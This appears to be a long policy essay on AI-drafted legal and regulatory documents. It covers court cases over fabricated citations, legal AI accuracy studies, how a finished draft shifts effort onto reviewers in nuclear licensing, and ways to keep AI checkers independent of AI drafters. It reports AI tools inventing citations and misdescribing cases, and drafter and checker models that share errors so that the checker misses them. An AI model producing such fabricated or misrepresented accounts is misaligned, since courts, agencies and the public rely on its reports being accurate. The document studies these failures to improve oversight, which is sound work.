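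A Delaware dispute shows how a draft can pass the easy checks and still be wrong. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, describes a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. Five days after he filed it, the opponents pointed out fictitious citations, false quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but it mostly removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions. For example, it cited a real case for the idea that fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest, usually have a financial stake in the organisation they serve. The case was about using company money for personal benefit and contained no such idea.

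Brinsa reports that the lawyer, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led internal training. The firm's written policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, and Rollo filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. Because the firm had safeguards, the court did not hold it jointly responsible, but it ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. Like the doctors who followed wrong diagnoses after 20 hours of AI training, he knew the general risk but missed the errors in his own brief.

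An AI checker could do some of the reading. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software splits an answer into claims and tests whether the retrieved text supports each one. This should work fairly well when a cited case is about something else, as in Delaware. It will probably work less well when a brief overstates a narrow ruling, because the text partly supports the claim. It also can't find a contrary case that the search never retrieved.

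There is little evidence on subtle errors. In the citation study described earlier, two language models sometimes agreed on a verdict that both experts rejected. If an AI drafter and an AI checker shared an error like this, a misread case would get past both. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) offers a benchmark for tools that detect legal hallucinations. Courts could ask vendors for results on similar tests before relying on their checkers.

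### How accurate the research tools are

Many legal research companies responded to invented citations by connecting language models to their own case databases. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools, including some that vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. Their results, published in 2025, showed hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* reports that general-purpose models had done worse in earlier research, with rates of at least 58 per cent.

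These tools have since improved, so the figures are mainly useful as history, but the kind of error the tools made still matters. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited real cases that did not support what the tools claimed. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court was still dealing with filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

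A later comparison with lawyers was more favourable to AI. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT, three specialised products and lawyers working without AI on 200 American legal research questions. The four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi, which makes one of the products, reports that it scored 80 per cent for accuracy and the lawyers 71 per cent. An answer counted as accurate only if it had no incorrect elements. Lawyers who distrust AI and do the research by hand will therefore not necessarily make fewer errors.

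In Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*, lawyers took 25 minutes per question, the specialised products took under five, and ChatGPT answered almost at once. These times don't include checking the AI's answer. A lawyer who spends 20 minutes reading the cases it cites saves little time, though the lawyer and the AI together may well produce a better answer than either alone.

Research questions are also easier to grade than briefs. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes made errors that a citation lookup would not catch: they conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

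In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran a randomised trial in which 60 law students did legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The weakest students gained the most in quality.

Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues. Law students completed six tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI (which searches a legal database) or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of their work. On the tasks where the gain was statistically significant, productivity, which combines quality and speed, rose by 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview and by 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent. Students using o1-preview submitted some hallucinated material, while those using Vincent submitted about as much hallucinated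 material as students without AI.

This is good evidence that AI can help with drafting and that access to real cases reduces fabrication. It is weaker evidence about the final check, because students in a study have no opponent or client and face no fine for a false citation.

### The opponent as a checker

Opponents found the errors in Georgia and Delaware and in both federal judges' decisions. They have a strong motive to look for errors, since discrediting the other side's authorities can win the case. They are also independent of the drafter, unlike a colleague in the same firm. The Delaware lawyer complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will rejected this because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

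But opponents miss errors too. In a 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authority in a motion by the company IBSpot.com. Among other errors, the motion cited cases that did not support its point or came from the wrong jurisdiction, and it quoted cases inaccurately. The court then waited to see how the opposing lawyers would respond, and they flagged one false quotation. They may have noticed more and decided the rest weren't worth raising, but if the court had relied on them, it would have known about only one of the eight.

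A California court has treated checking for invented citations as part of the opponent's job. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, it fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief that contained them. It also denied the opponent's request for legal fees because the opponent should have caught the errors itself, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*. This gives lawyers a reason to check, but the innocent side pays for the work. People who can't afford a lawyer or a research subscription will struggle to check citations themselves.

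The opponent's motive to find mistakes also has limits. Lawyers have little reason to look for mistakes that help their own client, and they may not challenge a misreading that both sides find convenient. If both sides use the same research tool, it could give them the same wrong account of a case. The judge would then probably take the opposing lawyers' agreement as a sign that the account was right.

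Courts sometimes rule without hearing from an opponent. They grant default judgments when a defendant doesn't respond, and they issue some urgent orders after hearing only one side. The original Georgia divorce was close to this, since the wife says she did not receive the papers in person and the husband relied on a published notice. Then only the judge and the judge's staff read the draft from outside the drafter's side, so they have to look up the cited cases themselves. The Pennsylvania court did this, but it had one motion to examine. A judge with hundreds of uncontested files may have time only to confirm that the cited cases exist.

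## Does a finished draft shift the burden of proof?

A judge who accepts a proposed order in an uncontested case only has to sign it, while one who doubts it has to find out what is wrong and write something else. Officials at a permitting agency face a similar choice if an AI tool gives them a complete draft of their decision. The legal burden of proof stays with the applicant, so an agency that remains unconvinced should still refuse the permit, but in practice the extra work falls on whoever disagrees with the draft.

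### The argument in steps

1. Without a draft, an agency can't approve an application until someone has written down why it meets the rules.
2. With a complete draft, approval needs no further writing, while disagreement needs evidence, time and a written reason.
3. A reviewer with limited hours therefore disputes only the claims that seem most worth the effort.
4. The other claims go into the signed determination, where readers can't tell them from claims that someone checked.

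Applicants have always sent agencies finished applications, but reviewers had to write the agency's own evaluation themselves. If AI drafts that too, approval no longer has to wait until someone has worked out the reasons for it. A drafted refusal instead makes refusing the easy choice, as with the denials that Cigna's doctors signed in batches.

The choice in step 3 can be written as an inequality. A reviewer should dispute a claim only if

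p × H > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, H is the harm if it stays in, and c is the cost of disputing it. This is a sensible rule, since nobody should spend a day on a misspelt name. It goes wrong if the reviewer underestimates p or H, or has too few hours to dispute every claim that passes the test.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI tool drafts a 208-page chapter of an NRC safety evaluation, the same length as the chapter Gordian wrote, and one engineer has 80 hours to review it. The other numbers here are invented. The chapter makes 10 claims a page, or 2,080. Reading it takes 20 hours, which leaves 60 for disputing claims. Each dispute takes 2 hours on average, including finding the source, working out the right answer and writing the objection. The table also gives the harm from an error in hours of staff time the agency would be willing to spend to prevent it.

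| Kind of claim | Number | Chance it is wrong (p) | Harm if wrong (H) | p × H | Worth 2 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine description | 1,900 | 0.5% | 20 hours | 0.1 hours | No |
| Technical finding | 150 | 4% | 100 hours | 4 hours | Yes |
| Safety limit | 30 | 2% | 1,000 hours | 20 hours | Yes |

All 180 technical findings and safety limits are worth disputing, but disputing them all would take 360 hours. The engineer has time for 30 claims and sensibly picks the safety limits, which removes about 43 per cent of the expected harm. The technical findings go unexamined and together contain an average of six errors.

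Now suppose there is no draft. The engineer needs 12 minutes to write each routine description and 2 hours to work out each of the other claims, for a total of 740 hours. After 80 hours, only about 11 per cent of the chapter exists, so the agency can't sign it. The same shortage of time delays the permit instead of letting 150 findings through. The delay is harmful if the reactor is safe, but at least everyone can see it.

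Good writing can make the problem worse by lowering the engineer's estimate of p. If smooth prose and plausible citations lead the engineer to think that only 1 per cent of the technical findings are wrong, p × H falls to 1 hour. The engineer would then leave the findings alone even with unlimited time.

An AI check can justify the same change. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5 per cent of true claims and misses 22 per cent of the drafter's errors, as in the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.26. When it clears a technical finding, the chance that the finding is wrong drops from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent, so the engineer can reasonably move on. But if the checker misses 79 per cent of the errors, the rate at which small models repeated their own mistakes on medical images, the chance drops only to 3.3 per cent, and the finding is still worth 2 hours of the engineer's time.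 An engineer who doesn't know how far the two systems' errors overlap can't tell which case applies.

The inequality also depends on reviewers counting the whole harm. The engineer spends the 2 hours and may get the blame for a missed deadline, while people living near the plant bear most of the risk. If the engineer counted less than a tenth of the harm, even the safety limits would not seem worth disputing.

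AI could also reduce c. If a tool cut each dispute to 20 minutes by finding the relevant source passages and helping write the objections, 60 hours would cover all 180 claims. A finished draft is much less of a problem if objecting to it is easy.

### How much of this has been tested

The best evidence that the effort of disagreeing matters comes from the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. Requiring workers to enter the correct figure when they rejected the AI's made them less likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the inequality, because requiring more effort discourages mistaken objections as well as sound ones.

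Studies of British adults' opinions and of security analysts' reports, among others, also provide good evidence that people keep most of a finished text. The evidence that polish makes readers less suspicious is weaker, because the paid editors who changed AI-written abstracts less may have had less to correct.

The NuScale review is evidence against the argument. The company submitted a complete application, and the NRC still asked roughly 4,000 formal questions. Its staff were specialists whose job was to question the applicant, and had to write their own evaluation afterwards. In complex cases, Colorado officials with AI drafts used the time they saved to edit. Neither example involved a finished approval waiting for a signature, but both suggest that people who see questioning as their job keep doing it.

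Nobody appears to have tested the whole chain directly, by giving reviewers the same file with a drafted approval, a drafted refusal or no draft, and comparing their decisions.

### What the signatory must have read

American law has long required officials to consider the evidence before they sign an order. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards challenged maximum rates set by the Secretary of Agriculture. They alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments. The Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this were true, because "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could collect and analyse the evidence, and the official could read it instead of listening to it, but he had to consider it himself.

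When the case came back in 1938, it emerged that the Secretary had read only parts of the record and had signed findings prepared by the officials who had argued the government's side. The Court threw out the order, mainly because the dealers had never had a proper chance to see and answer the government's claims. A similar problem could arise in a contested hearing if the parties don't see an AI draft until it is issued as the final decision.

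In 1941, in a later round of the same dispute, the Court said that judges should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. This makes the duty to read hard to enforce. Courts generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly, so a challenger needs strong evidence before a judge will allow questions. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents how judges have become less willing to presume this of the Trump administration.

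Courts can examine an agency's written reasons more easily. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its choice. An agency fails this test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. An evaluation could fail on the first ground if it left out snow loads, and on the second if it included a leakage limit that appears in no source.

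British courts can overturn irrational decisions, and Jenner & Block's *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption* suggests that a fabricated AI output could support a challenge on that ground. But a language model can write a good explanation that nobody at the agency has thought through. A court that sees only the explanation would have little reason to suspect this.

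Courts now defer more to agencies' environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what these studies cover and in how much detail. By March 2026, lower courts had cancelled only three agency actions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). But agencies can still lose. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted five Interior Department cases for 2025, and the department won only two of them outright.

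Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, expects courts to examine AI-written studies more closely, partly because a 2024 ruling ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. But that ruling was about what statutes mean, and most claims in an environmental study are about facts and predictions, where *Seven County* favours the agency. Judges defer on these because they assume that experts have exercised judgment. If no expert examined a finding, there was no judgment to defer to, but an outside group would have to prove that no expert had examined it. The group would also have to pay for the challenge, because after the signature the task of disputing a finding passes from the engineer to the public.

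### Agencies have signed applicants' drafts for decades

Environmental reviews are a good test of the objection that none of this is new. Applicants and their consultants have written much of the material in them since the 1970s. In 1972, an appeal court ruled in *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* that the commission could not rely on an impact statement written by the power authority that wanted to build the transmission line. The court was concerned that an applicant's statement would rest on "self-serving assumptions".

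Federal rules from 1978 allowed agencies to use applicants' material if they evaluated it independently and took responsibility for its accuracy. An agency that used such material in an impact statement had to name the people who had evaluated it. Agencies were supposed to verify acceptable work instead of redoing it. In 2023 Congress added a similar arrangement to NEPA. A company may now draft an environmental assessment or impact statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents.

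Much of the objection is right. A consultant paid by a pipeline company has a stronger motive to play down harm than a chatbot does, and the law managed this risk without banning such drafts. Ascher (2026) likewise says in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, a Harvard article from April, that none of the risks is entirely new, because senior officials have always had to rely on fallible subordinates. An agency could adopt the old duty for AI drafts without waiting for a new law.

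Still, AI could remove some of the conditions that made the old practice workable. The applicant's consultant and the agency's evaluator were different people who could notice different things. If both now rely on the same model, the evaluation may be less independent than it looks. The 1978 rules made certain contractors disclose any stake in the project, but a similar disclosure today would miss a shared model because it is not a stake. Officials also knew which way an applicant's draft would lean. Consultants took months to write an impact statement, which limited how much an agency had to evaluate at once.

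Courts have accepted the practice for decades, but this doesn't mean that it works well, because their acceptance is poor evidence of how many of the applicants' errors agencies caught.

### When an AI output becomes the decision

If officials nearly always follow an AI system, the system may in effect be making the decisions. The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she said was wrong. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could lose their legal protection because one company calculated the score and another acted on it.

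EU data protection law generally forbids purely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, with some exceptions. The ruling doesn't cover a company applying for a reactor licence, because the law protects individuals. It also leaves open how much reliance on an AI is too much. An official may accept 98 per cent of an AI's drafts because they rely on them blindly or because the drafts are good. Whether the official also accepts bad drafts would be a better sign of blind reliance.

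A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, governs federal agencies' use of AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to add safeguards to such systems or stop using them. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

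An AI draft that an official signs unchanged seems to meet this definition. But the agency could argue that the official's judgment was the principal basis and the draft was just a writing aid. The memorandum doesn't say how much checking an official must do for that to be true.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific about the person doing the checking. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the main list of high-risk uses. The list includes decisions on welfare benefits, asylum and credit, but not reactor licences or environmental permits as such.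 Even for listed uses, a tool that only does preparatory work can be exempt, and developers of drafting tools may well argue that theirs qualify.

Article 14 enables people to disagree with an AI system but doesn't give them time to do so. An engineer who could override the system and had 60 hours to review the chapter would still leave most of it unexamined.

### Two rulings from 2026

The clearest American ruling on AI-drafted reasons concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how Justin Fox, of the cost-cutting unit DOGE, pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity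 and inclusion) and requested an answer under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for grants to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany and to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

Fox put the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. The government could not name a single case in which he had reviewed ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed and spared the grant. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know ChatGPT was involved. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose rationale showed no link to DEI, and its staff refused. They then sent the termination letters with his name typed at the bottom, which McMahon called "a fig leaf".

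The lists made cancellation the default, so McDonald had to argue for the grants he wanted to keep. That resembles the burden-shifting argument, but he lost because DOGE overruled him, not because objecting took too long, so the case is better evidence that a signature can hide how a decision was made.

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The decision did not rest on *State Farm*, so it leaves open whether an official with the proper authority may adopt reasons written by AI. McMahon did not let the government blame ChatGPT for the classifications, because DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and adopted the answers. The main lesson, according to Ascher (2026) in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, is that language models are tools, and that agencies get into trouble when they treat them as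 decision-makers.

The use of ChatGPT became known only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to complete the record. People who challenge an ordinary permit may never learn that AI drafted it, so they won't know to ask whether anyone checked the draft.

A second ruling, reported in September 2026, concerned documents in which the Department of Health and Human Services invited applications for teenage pregnancy grants. The judge found that the department had based its policy on citations to studies that don't exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The invented citations appeared where the law required evidence. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) adds that the department had misrepresented real studies.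 As in the Delaware brief, such misrepresentations are harder to catch than invented citations.

### How much of a regulation AI may write

Regulations take a lot of writing because an agency has to explain its reasons and respond to significant public comments. DOGE proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Its plan gave a person 12 minutes to review an AI-written proposal, which would be too short to dispute even one technical finding in the worked example. The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini would also leave most of the writing to AI.

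Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency that simply approves such drafts would probably break the law. They would require the agency to explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results, as courts already require for mathematical models. Officials would also have to consider the evidence and comments themselves. Ascher and Lewis note that a federal appeals court has warned agencies against relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries of comments, and that an AI summary could be skewed too.

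The comparison with mathematical models works best when the AI's output is itself evidence. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether comments support or oppose a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). If the agency relies on the resulting count, it should be able to show that the tool classifies comments correctly. The AI's methods matter much less if it only writes up a conclusion that officials have reached and checked themselves.

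Others see AI mainly as a lawful way to save time. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, written by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond for businesses that need permits, says AI could shorten drafting, data analysis and comment review. It advises companies to make sure agencies document and supervise their use of AI, and notes that courts haven't settled how much deference decisions made with AI will get. The Interior Department similarly requires a "human in the loop". DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI.

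Both camps accept AI drafts if people review them. They disagree about how much review is enough and how much of it an agency must be able to prove. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that their analysis is provisional and that the rubber-stamping they describe may turn out to be unrealistic.

Ascher's Harvard article proposes a more practical test, under which agencies should not use a language model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to check a model's claim that it is consistent with every court decision. The article also says that agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review. Its treatment of agreement between repeated answers as a reason for more confidence is less convincing, since the ten drafts in the VeriHarness study often agreed on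 wrong values.

In the worked example, disputing a technical finding or safety limit takes the engineer 2 hours, as long as working it out from the evidence. By Ascher's test, the engineer should write the 180 findings and limits and let AI draft the 1,900 routine descriptions. That would save most of the 380 hours the descriptions would otherwise take, but the chapter would need at least 360 hours of an engineer's time instead of 80.

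## How should review be organised so that it stays independent?

An agency that can't spare 360 hours of engineers' time for one chapter has to choose which checks to keep. Engineers have long faced the same choice with designs and software, and their standards define what makes a check independent.

### What engineers mean by an independent check

The quality rules for American nuclear plants date from 1970 and form Appendix B to part 50 of the federal energy regulations. Criterion III requires an applicant to have the design of safety-related equipment checked by "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design". The checkers may come from the same organisation as the designers, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, a copy of the rules as of August 2026. They can review the design, repeat the calculation by a different or simpler method, or run tests.

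A related rule on storing spent fuel, which FindLaw reproduces, excludes people who were "responsible for" the original design from checking it. The difference from Appendix B hardly matters when engineers do their own work, but it could matter a lot with AI. An engineer who runs a drafting tool is responsible for the draft but arguably didn't perform the drafting, so under Appendix B that engineer could claim to be an independent checker of the tool's text. The spent fuel wording rules out that claim, so it is the better one to copy.

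Appendix B applies to applicants' design work. It doesn't cover writing or the NRC's own evaluations, so an agency would have to adopt the principle voluntarily for AI drafts.

Software engineers have a more detailed definition in standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The edition that IEEE (2004) published distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** the checkers did not build the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they first test whether it contains errors that could hide errors in the product.
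- **Managerial:** a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- **Financial:** someone outside the development team controls the checkers' budget, so the developers can't cut it.

NRC's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorses that edition, with exceptions, for software in reactor safety systems. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition.

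The rule on shared tools fits AI review closely. If the applicant and the agency use the same model, the agency should test whether that model misses the kinds of error found in the applicant's drafts. Financial independence can fail even when the models differ. A vendor that sells drafting software to reactor companies and checking software to the NRC would lose drafting customers if its checking software often led the NRC to send their chapters back.

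Managerial independence is hard to keep under an 18-month limit. According to a National Academies Press text on software verification, critical deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut independent checking when they should expand it. Appendix B requires quality staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

Some outside checks are also getting narrower. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional, streamlined alternative to Appendix B, which would in some cases end the agency's oversight of suppliers. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC announced a rule focusing its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on safety-significant issues, including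 "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. It is reasonable to concentrate scarce experts on new designs, but a chapter on a familiar design may then have no reader outside the NRC's staff, and agencies will most readily leave familiar designs to AI.

### What "other than" could mean for two copies of a model

A language model is neither an individual nor a group, so Criterion III doesn't settle whether a second copy counts as a different checker. Read literally, the rule requires only that the people be different, so two engineers who each paste the chapter into the same chatbot would satisfy it, even if neither added anything to the chatbot's answer.

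NRC's *Quality Assurance Requirements for the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (1976), a guide to the rule, gives a more useful test, based on what a person has already decided or controls. Under it, someone should not verify a design, whatever their job title, if they are the designer's immediate supervisor, specified a single design approach, ruled out certain considerations, or set the design inputs.

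AI systems can fail this test in ways that are easy to overlook. A search tool that selects the passages for both drafter and checker sets the inputs, and a relevance cut-off that drops the wind and snow loads rules out a consideration. A prompt that fixes the outline of the argument specifies the approach. An AI agent that assigns the writing and then judges the result acts as a supervisor. A second copy of the drafting model could pass on all four counts if it had its own search and instructions, but two different models could not if they shared a search tool.

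The 1976 test still relies on the assumption that a different person thinks differently, which isn't true of two copies of a model. The medical image study showed that a model that redoes its own work tends to repeat its mistakes. A fair reading of "other than" would therefore also need evidence of how well the checker performs. The agency could collect errors that engineers have found in a tool's earlier drafts, give them to the proposed checker and count how many it accepts. A checker that accepts most of them is not "other than" the drafter in any useful sense, whoever built it.

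### Judging before reading

The simplest way to protect a reviewer from anchoring on a draft is to have them record a judgment before they open it. This also leaves a first answer on file, which is needed for the strict measure of automation bias.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who had to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a pictured meal. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. With these "cognitive forcing" designs, participants accepted wrong advice less often than with designs that simply showed the advice and an explanation. But the designs that helped most were also the least popular, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

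Answering first can also make reviewers less accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. An engineer who has committed to a figure may likewise defend it against a correct draft, so a colleague should use the source data to settle any mismatch.

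Writing first works better for numbers and lists of topics than for wording, where it did little to protect the British adults in the opinion study. A list of topics is particularly useful for the time it takes, since the reviewer can write one in a few hours and then compare it with the draft to look for omissions.

Having reviewers record a judgment before they see the draft controls when they see it, but not what evidence they use. An independent calculation also controls the evidence, because the checker works from the test data without needing the draft. Criterion III already accepts "alternate or simplified" calculations as a way to check a design. A different method is useful because repeating the same one tends to repeat the mistake. An ordinary physics program doesn't share a language model's errors, but an AI that prepares the program's input file can still enter the wrong pressure.

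The calculation should start from the instrument's original readings, because a calculation based on a later report would keep any wrong value in that report. This takes 2 hours per claim, so an agency has time to do it for the safety limits but probably not for every technical finding.

### Tying each claim to a source

An agency can require the drafting tool to link every claim to a passage that a person or a plain program can look up. Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, in *From Data to Evidence*, built such a system at Idaho National Laboratory and used it to draft the safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The system records each source passage's document, page and section, along with a fingerprint of the text. The model has to cite a passage for every factual claim and insert a marker wherever the files contain nothing on a required topic.

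The first draft took about 90 minutes. Of its 47 AI-written sections, 28 contained a total of 201 markers. These markers make some omissions visible, but the system can mark a gap only if someone has put the topic on its list. The system also labels old versions of documents as superseded, which reduces the risk of relying on withdrawn guidance.

The first draft still contained four critical factual errors. One section listed the fuel as highly enriched uranium, but the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The search had found generic NRC guidance about other reactors, so a claim could be based on a real passage and still be false about this one.

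The team's automatic check would probably be poor at catching this kind of error. It scores how similar each sentence is to the retrieved passages and flags those below a threshold. "Highly enriched" and "low-enriched" can appear in almost identical sentences, so a sentence with the wrong term can still score well. An optional second copy of the model then reviews only the flagged sentences. Mandelli and colleagues suggest submitting its log to show that the draft had "independent review". That overstates the review, because the second copy uses the evidence that the drafter's search selected and is never given errors that the similarity check missed.

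The team's simple program for comparing numbers is easier to trust. It found three parameters that differed between sections, including the reactor's rated power. It can't convert units, so it would also report a conflict between 500 psi and 3.45 MPa, which are the same pressure, but that false alarm is harmless. After redrafting nine sections, the team counted no remaining unsupported claims. The team doesn't report how many errors its checks missed.

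*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a British planning tool that combines AI with plain rules in a similar way. A model looks for the north arrow and scale on a site plan, then an ordinary program tests whether the council allows that scale. An officer confirms or overrides the result. In a controlled trial before the live pilot, the tool cut the median time per document from 65 to 35 seconds. Users accepted 92 per cent of its suggestions, but this doesn't show whether they would have rejected a wrong one.

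Checking claims does not catch text that makes none. At a 2026 conference, the consultant Lauren Schramm showed a paragraph from an environmental review that mentioned the importance of wetlands four times and promised mitigation without naming any measure or amount. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Where AI Fits, and Where It Doesn't* reports that agencies already receive documents like this. A citation checker would find little wrong with Schramm's paragraph, so a reviewer also has to ask what each section establishes.

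A program can confirm a quotation or a number almost instantly, so most of the time goes to having a person read the cited passages.

### A different model, and one told to object

Using another developer's model as the checker is easy to arrange, but pairing models from different families has produced small gains in direct tests. It also requires a second contract and often leads to more false alarms. An agency should do it if the second model is also good at finding errors, and should ask both vendors which underlying model they use.

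Giving the checker a different task may help more than using a model from a different developer. A model told to write the strongest case for refusal has to look for weaknesses instead of deciding whether the draft seems acceptable. This also addresses the shift in the burden of proof, because a signatory who receives both a finished approval and a finished refusal has no more writing to do for one choice than for the other.

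The closest evidence comes from experiments on debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. So even copies of one model can be useful opponents when someone assigns them opposite sides.

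Those questions had a known right answer, though, and one debater always had the job of defending it. In a permit review, a model arguing for refusal can't raise a problem it doesn't recognise, so an error it shares with the drafting model may go unmentioned. It will also always produce objections, including bad ones. In a 2001 study of human groups, Nemeth and colleagues found that someone playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed.

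An agency can limit the waste by accepting only objections that cite a passage in the source files or name a topic missing from the draft. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would improve permit reviewers' decisions.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener noticed the image and then shows them the result. An agency could similarly plant known errors in a draft to measure how many its reviewers miss. This might also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

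Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a coordinator plants 20 errors in a chapter, and the reviewers find 14 of them, or 70 per cent, along with 7 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the chapter had about 10 real errors and about 3 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent, which would put the number of real errors between about 8 and 15.

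The assumption about difficulty matters more than the sample size. In the emissions study, misspelt numbers were much easier to catch than conceptual errors, so a coordinator who planted only misspellings would get a falsely reassuring result. The planted errors should come from mistakes the tool has made, and some should be omissions, which the coordinator creates by deleting a topic. The coordinator also has to remove every planted error before anyone signs, which isn't necessary in airport screening because the false images appear only on the screen.

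Planted errors can reveal only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, an agency can have an engineer work out a random sample of findings from the source files, without seeing the draft or using any AI. Auditors also sample at random, because samples chosen by hand tend to reflect what staff already suspect.

In the worked example, the chapter has 150 technical findings. Suppose 6 are still wrong after all the other checks, and an engineer works out 30 findings chosen at random and makes no mistakes. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 6 is about 74 per cent. If only one wrong finding remains, the chance is 20 per cent. Even if all 30 sampled findings are right, as many as 12 of the 150 could plausibly be wrong, by the usual 95 per cent standard.

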